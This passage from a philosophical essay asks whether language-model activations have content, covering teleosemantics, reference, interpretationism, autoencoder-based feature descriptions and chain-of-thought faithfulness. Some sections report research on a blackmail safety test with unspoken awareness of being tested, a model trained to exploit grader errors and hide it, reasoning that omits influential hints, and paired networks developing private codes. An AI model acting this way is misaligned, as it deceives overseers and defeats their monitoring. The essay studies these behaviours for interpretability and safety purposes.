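and any proposition outside the human set is a hallucination. Only the person also has direct experience of the world.

This is a good description of how people use a model as a source of information, but it cannot show that activations lack content. Floridi and his colleagues deliberately leave the model's statistical workings out of their framework and define the step from output to propositions as the user's interpretation, so they would miss any content in the activations.

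### Whether prediction selects only for tracking text

The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, a model improves only by predicting text. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin objects that such training seems unable to give an internal state the function of tracking anything beyond text.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that tracking the world could be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Their main case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in the quarter of the game's possible openings that the researchers had left out of its training. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white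 or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a square, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

Adam Shai and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state. Networks trained only on the symbols developed activations that encoded how likely each unseen state was. Training a network to predict symbols can therefore lead it to represent the states that produce them.

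A critic can reply that these networks still track facts about text. The moves so far determine the position on an Othello board, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a property of the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a grammar. Other researchers have found that the model relies partly on a collection of local rules, so its representation of the board is less unified than the probe results suggest.

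If the critic's reply relies only on the fact that every activation depends on the text, the same reasoning would imply that toads represent only patterns of light, since everything a toad sees depends on the light reaching its eyes. Few people would accept that conclusion. The important difference between toads and models is in what counts as success, because a toad that snaps at a perfect image of a fly goes hungry, while a model that perfectly predicts a false sentence has succeeded completely.

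Suppose a model learns from newspapers that report the weather in Leeds. A state that tracks whether it rained will help the model predict several reports of the same day. But if every newspaper copied one false report of rain, training would favour tracking the report over tracking the weather. So training a model to predict text favours tracking the world only as far as the text matches the world. That may be enough in a game with strict rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim about this first stage of training only tentatively and for limited domains.

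Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the later training on human ratings. Suppose one state tracks what people usually write about Australia's capital, while another tracks which city is the capital. If raters reward true answers, training strengthens the second state's influence. That state then persists because it carries information about Australia, so carrying that information is its function, and it misrepresents Australia when it indicates the wrong city.

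Raters can share a false belief, which was also a problem for Williams's appeal to success. Developers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding results that a machine checks, such as whether a program runs, since a broken program fails whatever anyone believes about it. Fine-tuning also begins with a model that already has many of its states, and it may leave some of them unchanged simply because no rating depended on them, in which case they gain no new function. To find out, researchers would have to study how the model changed during training, because the finished weights do not show why training kept those states.

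Suppose the direction labelled "deception" formed while the model was learning to predict stories, because tracking which characters were lying helped it predict that they would tend to contradict themselves later. The direction's function would then be to track lies by characters. It might also respond when the model itself makes a false claim, but according to teleosemantics it would not thereby represent the model's own lying, because that response played no part in why training kept the direction. If later training used the same direction to penalize the model for lying, the direction's content could change.

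Training may also select for tracking something that no human word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its standards of success differ so much from ours. If so, a researcher's label could be wrong even if it was the best word available.

### A copy with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman would talk and act like the original, but neither evolution nor learning would have selected any of his states to track anything. According to classical teleosemantics, his thoughts about Paris would therefore have no content, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

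A network would correspond to Swampman if its random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly. It would answer every question as that model does, and steering it would have the same effects. A copy of a trained model is not a Swampman, because its weights come from the original's training. A causal role theorist would give the accidental network's states the same contents as the trained model's, while a defender of teleosemantics would have to deny that the accidental network's states have any content.

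The denial is less absurd than it sounds. If a volcano produced a metal disc identical to a pound coin, the disc would work in a vending machine but would not be money. Similarly, predicting what the accidental network will do next doesn't require knowing its history. History matters only for deciding whether one of its states is in error, because without the right history the state has no function it could fail to perform.

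According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks Swampman would acquire them as he learned from feedback. This view helps Swampman more than it helps the accidental network, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot learn from feedback as a person does. Goldstein and Levinstein count adapting to examples and corrections within a conversation as learning, but the network would lose anything it learned this way when the conversation ended.

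In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks the prior question of how a system comes to represent anything at all. For the kind of representation Wu has in mind, a state must be directed at something, later processing must respond to what the state is about, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Misrepresentation must also count as a failure within the system's own organization, not merely to an observer. Wu argues that the leading theories presuppose part of what they need to explain. In Dretske's account, for example, the dog's state can acquire the job of indicating a walk only because the dog already has the machinery to use such states. Wu thinks that language models have not clearly made the transition to representation.

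The charge of circularity seems weaker for networks than for animals. Engineers can describe training completely, without mentioning content, as adjusting initially random weights to reduce a number. Wu's requirement about failure is harder to meet. Training calculates the error outside the network, and the finished model usually runs without that calculation. But a toad that snaps at a pellet may not register its mistake either, so this requirement might also rule out toads. Even if Wu is right, we still have to explain what a state is about in any system that does represent something, which Wu treats as a separate problem.

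### Words that bring their history with them

The language community offers another way to fix meaning, one that does not depend on what training rewarded. In Mandelkern and Linzen's main example, a student named Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence in an unreliable source. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

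Saul Kripke explained such cases by a causal chain. People give someone a name, and the name keeps its reference as others pick it up and pass it on. Luke's use of "Peano" leads back to Peano through the author of the sentence he read. Putnam added that people rely on experts. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they use it for whatever tree experts call an elm.

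Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a model trained on the sentence that Luke read. If Luke needs no experience of Peano to refer to him, the model's lack of experience is no obstacle either. Critics object that the model was trained only on strings of symbols, and that the form of a string does not determine what it refers to, but these strings also have histories. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano.

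The argument requires the model to belong to the language community, or at least to inherit its chains of reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but still think that reference depends partly on speakers' intentions. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of such an intention, because engineers build models to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Millière and Buckner also point out that tokens do not always correspond to words, so someone has to show that a model's output is the same word that the community uses.

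Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a more radical externalism for AI in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They agree that AI systems' outputs can refer, but think the standard externalist theories are too closely modelled on human speakers. Kripke's chain, for instance, relies on human intentions to pass a name along. They therefore want philosophers to find the more general pattern behind such theories and apply it to AI. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories already make a good case that the outputs refer. Cappelen and Dever's approach also risks being too general, since the resulting theory might attribute reference to systems that intuitively refer to nothing. They would therefore have to defend their choice of what to leave out.

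Inherited chains cannot explain every name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald start from the idea that a language model is like a library, whose texts have meaning because people wrote them. They then raise the "novel reference problem". A model can draw a castle out of keyboard characters, name its left tower "Zib" and then discuss Zib. No earlier speaker used that name for that tower, so the model cannot have inherited the name's reference.

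They suggest that the model may have intentions, if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a simpler capacity to have a particular object in mind, which a model might achieve in processing what it has read or drawn. One could also argue that the name refers only once a human reader adopts it. But if the model consistently uses "Zib" for the left tower before anyone reads its output, something in the model seems to connect the name to that tower. The reference of "Zib" would then depend on an internal state, which apparently need not be true of "Peano".

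### From the word to the state

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words a model produces can refer. They leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, and their conclusion does not automatically extend to its activations. Moving from a model's words to its thoughts requires a further argument. People hardly notice this step with Luke because they already assume that he has thoughts and is expressing them, and the same assumption makes Izzy's case persuasive.

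A word can refer to something even when no internal state of whatever produced the word is about that thing. The word "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano, but no state of the printing press is about him. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. If one of the sentences were about Peano, what she said might well be meaningful even though she was thinking only about the vowels.

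Unlike a printing press, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its outputs cannot simply inherit their meaning from a human author. On their account, the model's internal states acquire content through information and selection, and its outputs get their meaning from those states. Mandelkern and Linzen use their chain to explain what the word refers to, not what any internal state represents. Either argument could therefore succeed even if the other failed, and proving that the word refers does not prove that the state does.

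It is also unclear which internal state would inherit the word's reference. Before a model prints "Peano", one part of its activation may track that the topic is arithmetic, another that a surname should come next, and another the token it is about to produce. The word's history does not determine which of these refers to Peano. The same state might also lead the model to write "he" or "the Italian logician", so its content cannot simply be that of the word the model prints.

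One can object that the causal chain runs through the model. Peano's contemporaries wrote about him, later authors repeated his name, training changed the weights, and an activation produced the word "Peano". If the word refers to Peano because of this chain, it may seem arbitrary to deny that the activation just before it does too. But when two people discuss Peano by telephone, the signal is also a link in such a chain, and it carries his name because it encodes the sound of the word. An activation that is about to produce "Peano" could refer to him in the same limited way, as his name in numerical form. This would not give content to an earlier state that helps the model work out who the text is about.

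Burge's case provides better support, because it concerns a man's belief as well as his words. If a community can fix the content of his thought about arthritis, perhaps it can also fix the content of a model's state. But the man already had many beliefs about his illness, and he accepted the doctor's authority over the word. A model may accept the doctor's correction too, but if it also accepted false corrections, it would just be agreeing with users, not deferring to the community. A model that accepted corrections matching expert usage and resisted others would be better evidence, provided the same internal state was responsible for its use of the word in each case.

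The most convincing argument for the step would combine the word's history with facts about the state. Suppose a state is active when a text names Peano, calls him "he" or describes his axioms for arithmetic, and that replacing it with the corresponding state for Gödel changes the model's answers about the man's nationality and work. Suppose also that training kept this state because it helped the model answer correctly about Peano. The word's causal history would then explain why the text carried information about Peano, and the state's selection in training and use by the model would explain why this state represents him.

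The two kinds of history can still conflict. Suppose almost everything written under the name "Peano" in a model's training text were true of Gödel. On Kripke's account, the word would still refer to Peano, but the model's internal state for the word would carry information mainly about Gödel. A follower of Kripke could say that the state contains many errors about Peano, as Luke's belief does, while a defender of teleosemantics might conclude that it represents Gödel.

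The word's meaning can also change after training ends. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that if meaning depends on a community's practices, models can change it when people adopt their outputs. They cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Suppose that doctors, influenced partly by such texts, began to use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. When a model trained before the change used the word with them, it would have the wider meaning. But the model's weights and training history would be unchanged, so if training fixes content, its internal state would still be about a disease of the joints.

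## Descriptions that researchers and other models attach to states

People who want to know what a model's state means usually read a description written by a researcher or another model, and rarely trace the state's history through the training data. On one influential theory, being open to interpretation is part of having content, even though such a description seems only to report content that the state already has.

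### Content as the best interpretation

Philosophers call this theory interpretationism, and its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. It holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation would assign to it. One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from its electronics, but a chess player can predict many of them by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett thought that if this strategy works reliably, the computer has those goals and beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but the chair has one, and you can be wrong about where it is.

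This is the strongest case for treating an observer's label as more than a report, because under the theory no further fact could make the best interpretation wrong. But only the best interpretation has this authority, and the one a researcher has written down may be worse. Naming a direction "deception" doesn't make it about deception, just as marking the wrong spot on a chair doesn't move the chair's centre of gravity.

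Critics object that an interpreter must already have thoughts with content, so interpretation can't be the source of content. This objection is especially natural when one language model labels another's states, since someone would then have to interpret the first model too. An interpretationist can reply that the best interpretation fixes a state's content even if nobody carries it out, just as a chair has a centre of gravity even if nobody calculates it.

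Interpretationism also fits whole systems better than single states. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was accurate and useful, but no part of the program represented that rule, and the tendency came from many parts working together.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an interpreter of an AI system should start from the computational facts, including a network's weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. The proposal adapts a 1974 thought experiment by David Lewis, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour, not internal states. Lewis's task was never practical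 with a human subject, but researchers can record nearly everything a network does and rerun it under different conditions.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that even a perfect interpreter with all the facts could not settle on a single correct translation. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, and pointing at the rabbit also points at them. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to work out which expression in the language means "the same as". A translator who preferred rabbit parts could take that expression to mean "part of the same animal as".

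Quine's indeterminacy of translation is the claim that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, and that no physical fact would make one of them the correct one. The same problem arises in labeling a direction in a model's activations, since the labels "rabbit" and "attached rabbit parts" would predict that the same passages activate it.

This did not trouble Davidson, who compared different manuals to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The comparison seems right for rabbits, where the choice of manual need not change any prediction about what the model will do. It would be wrong for the direction labelled "deception", because a state that tracks lies by characters in stories would lead to different predictions from one that tracks the model's own lies, and an interpretation that confused the two would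 be worse.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers argues that even a correct label often leaves out what matters most. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete sentence may not be enough, because a model that represents members of some group being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

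Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards something that could be true or false. He calls this "propositional interpretability". Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. These attitudes need not involve a mind. In Chalmers's broad sense of the term, even a thermostat has attitudes, because it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal.

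To write such a log, researchers would need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers notes that these theories increasingly appeal to both information and use, as Harding's tests do. Appealing to information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, while appealing to use works better for those concepts but often allows several interpretations.

### How features get their names

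Many machine-written labels belong to the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks that rebuild an activation from a few of many learned directions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual training objective:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and h lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalizes differences between x and x̂, and the second penalizes the total activity of the features. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

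This objective doesn't involve words, so the features get their names afterwards. A language model drafts a description of a feature, then uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The description's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

A label with a high score predicts what triggers a feature, but that may not be what the feature represents. Chalmers discusses a feature that Anthropic found in one of its models and labelled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. But a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. So the feature may mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than anything the model represents.

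Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the scoring procedure to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and had another model write and test descriptions of the features. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input. The scores then fell almost to chance.

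The random networks probably did so well because they still turn different words into different activations. A feature that is active only for the word "bank" is easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens. The scores of trained and random networks also differed more when the models were smallest.

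An interpretationist can explain what the random networks lack. Their output is noise, so treating a feature as a thought about banks wouldn't help anyone predict what the network will do.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder tests a description differently, by checking whether another network can recover the activation from it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues).

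It uses two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The first, a verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation h inserted where one token's row of numbers would normally go. It then writes a description z of four or five short passages.

The second network, the reconstructor, has only the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned adjustment turns its last activation into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the two:

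L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

taken over many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them.

The reconstructor learns by gradually adjusting its weights to reduce this error. Because the verbalizer has to choose separate words, it learns by reinforcement instead, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the results as variance explained, which is 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstructor's error and V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If V were 1 and L were 0.3, the variance explained would be 0.7.

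Training was unstable when both networks started as plain copies of the model. The verbalizer wrote nonsense, because the original model had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries of the texts that had produced the activations. To get these summaries, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This first stage brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

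In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line, before it had written the next one, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results.

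With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, the description corresponded to something that affected the rhyme.

The steering might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it was planning. The researchers designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd numbers became more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

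### When the text became a code

The loss doesn't require a description to mean what it seems to mean. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. The two networks had developed a code that people couldn't understand but that let the reconstructor recover the activations from the verbalizer's text.

A variation on the relabelled model shows why the loss can't prevent this. Let π be any one-to-one rule for exchanging descriptions. It might turn "a rhyme about a rabbit" into "gravel spoon under by". Suppose a new verbalizer writes π(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and a new reconstructor undoes the exchange before doing what the old one did, so that AR′(z) = AR(π⁻¹(z)). Then

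AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z).

The reconstructions and the loss are all unchanged, so the garbled text carries information about the activations without having any ordinary meaning.

The model under study was the same whether its verbalizer wrote English or gibberish. This is a serious problem for the view that such labels fix content, because it would mean that the researchers changed what the model's states meant by training a different network to describe them. It is much more plausible that the states kept whatever content they had and only the descriptions changed.

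The descriptions stay in English because of the training on summaries and a penalty for moving too far from the style it taught. An autoencoder built from the cipher-trained model, using summaries in cipher, would write "turnip" where the original model's autoencoder wrote "Paris", and it would rebuild the activation equally well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes in their finished autoencoders. They shuffled the passages in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor evidently did not depend much on exact wording.

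But a code could also consist of ordinary sentences that are false, and such a code might survive translation. If the verbalizer had come to write "king" whenever the activation encoded a queen, a translator would translate it into French as "roi", and the reconstructor might still recover the activation for a queen.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small networks that read stories and market scenes built from templates, which made every claim checkable. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend partly on false wording. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not been trained with the same verbalizer, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction, in the parts of the descriptions that contained codes, fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the false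 ones were a convention shared only by the two original networks.

Dingeto also tested a publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by replacing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher, because in a control the test often failed to detect a topic that the activation was known to encode. Even so, a description can evidently score well when it gets the gist of a text right but the details wrong.

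### Identifying a state without explaining it

The descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoders also contained made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text named a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

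Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think a description can pick out an activation without giving a true account of what it does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it shows the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough to locate the activation. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction of the activation, and the truth of the claim would not directly affect it.

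True explanations could still help indirectly if a state's activation also encodes what the state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the results were noisy. But they tested only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether the same is true of claims about the model's reasoning.

Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested an explanatory claim more directly, using two released autoencoders. The models answered survey questions with and without pressure towards one answer, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier then took the descriptions of the activations under pressure as input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 at identifying the model's answer and 0.81 at identifying the answer that the pressure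 favoured. It scored only 0.60 at identifying whether the pressure had changed the answer, which an auditor would most want to know.

A probe on the same activations did better, so the descriptions left out information that the activations contained. In a separate set of questions, Sood added a sentence to each description correctly stating whether the pressure had worked. This helped the reconstructor no more than adding the opposite statement. Training for reconstruction therefore seems to have done little to reward these verbalizers for reporting the influence.

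### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The difference between identifying a state and explaining it matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. In one safety test, a model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and researchers see whether it blackmails the engineer. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested. Yet a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

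Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the activations at fifty random positions in each transcript. They counted the model as aware of a test if any description of those activations indicated it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted the model as aware in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

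The measure also rose and fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might instead track whether a prompt is artificial or has the usual format of a benchmark, which would produce the same results.

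An interpretationist would ask whether attributing a belief to the model helps predict its other behavior. A person who suspects a test may behave more carefully, and may relax on learning that the situation is real. If the model's state had similar effects across many tasks, calling it a belief would do more than label a response to odd prompts.

### Whose knowledge a description conveys

Some descriptions are true of the text but reveal nothing about the model that read it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper studies two earlier types of verbalizer that answer questions about activations. LIT trains the verbalizer for this purpose, while Patchscopes can use a copy of the model without that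 training.

In their first control, they gave a language model the original text and the question, without any activations. The questions covered six subjects, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

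On average, neither method beat the text alone.

For the second control, Li and colleagues trained a network to recover the text from the activations and had a language model answer from the recovered text. The language model answered 82 percent of the questions about currencies correctly, compared with 79 percent for LIT, and 58 percent of those about athletes' positions, compared with 66 percent for LIT. A verbalizer could therefore answer many questions by recovering the text and using its own general knowledge.

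For the third control, the researchers invented people with countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained only the target model on their biographies, so that it knew things the other model did not. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names, and 3 percent of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

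They then reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned about the made-up people and the target model had not. In 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the question, LIT gave the answers that the verbalizer had learned. A faithful description should never have included these answers, because the target model had no information about these people.

The reversed test is the most damaging because the verbalizer was clearly describing its own knowledge. The zero scores are harder to interpret because the activations may have held little of this information in an easily readable form. In a related experiment, a probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

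Newer question-answering verbalizers face the same difficulty. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses tests that require information absent from the input text. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that such verbalizers hallucinate, and that they are hard to evaluate because they may be recovering the input text.

### Which criticisms autoencoders answer

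Natural language autoencoders avoid some of these problems. Nobody asks the verbalizer a question, so it can't guess an answer from the question. Its descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which led researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers probably would not have thought to ask about such data in advance.

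A plausible but generic description would also reconstruct the activation badly. The verbalizer sometimes quotes from the text but can't copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But the design doesn't stop the verbalizer from adding information it already has, as long as the addition does little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their main quantitative tests, so those tests can't show that the information is privileged.

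They report more promising results from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in an automatic grader and to hide this. An auditing agent with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the model's training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights contained the same information. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a verbalizer is most likely to seem faithful when it shares this information with the model it describes.

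Later tests separate the two models better. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers made for the original models, and not retrained, still named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. They couldn't have learned it from the fine-tuning, though they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues had a verbalizer describe the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. This revealed the word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtracting one activation from the other should remove much of what the text contributes.

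In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest to meeting Li and colleagues' first control. They asked a small Qwen model to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The descriptions gave access to information that the smaller model had encoded but couldn't report when asked.

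### Training states to match their labels

Researchers can also train verbalizers to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by adding a short final stage in which another language model, acting as a judge, rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. When they had earlier tried this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the method doesn't directly make claims about the model's reasoning more reliable.

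Dingeto changed the target model instead, training it so that extra outputs could predict chosen facts about each story from its activations. New verbalizers then described these facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for a pretrained model with 160 million parameters. A probe could reliably read the chosen facts from its activations, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly only about 45 percent of the time.

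In this case, the researcher's labels helped cause the activations to carry certain information, rather than only reporting what was already there. On a teleosemantic theory, the labels may also have helped fix the activations' content, because training selected the activations for carrying that information.

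## The model's own words: written reasoning, self-reports and new vocabulary

When a person sincerely says that she is thinking about her sister, we usually take her word for it. If a model's words about itself had the same authority, they might settle what its internal states mean, and nobody would need a second network to describe them.

Even a person's words can be an unreliable guide to his thoughts. Suppose a man leaves a party early because he can't stand his brother-in-law. If he tells the host that it is getting late, which is true, he leaves out the cause. If he says, and even believes, that the music drove him out, he misstates it. And if he tells his wife that they should check on the cat, which they have agreed means "let's go", his words no longer have their ordinary English meaning. A model's words can be unreliable in the same three ways, and each has different implications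 for what its states mean.

### Reasoning that omits or misstates a cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Researchers can't read that reasoning directly, so they often introduce a cause themselves and check whether the text mentions it.

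*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

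Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 percent for a newer DeepSeek model, so low rates are not inevitable. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A simple keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognize a hint's influence internally and then suppress it. But the reasoning is also text that the model writes, and a model can mention a hint without saying that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it could write that the user suggests C, add that it will work the problem out independently, and still arrive at C because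 of the suggestion.

Asking a model opposite questions can show that it has misstated its reasoning, even when the prompt contains no hint. Suppose a model says yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire and when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine, and gives an argument each time. Something other than the arguments, perhaps a tendency to say yes, probably produced at least one of the answers.

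*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a clearer case, because Lindsey supplied the cause himself. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. When he also added a direction for bread to its activations as it read the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it gave a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the direction after the answer did not have this effect, so the model's claim depended partly on its earlier state, although the reason it gave was false.

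These cases are a problem for the view that a model's own words fix what its states mean. If the invented reason had fixed the content of the earlier state, that reason could not have been wrong about it. The omitted hints are also a problem, because some state carried the hint's influence to the answer even though the model attached no words to that state. A defender of the view could say that this state had no content, but then content would not help explain why the model changed its answer.

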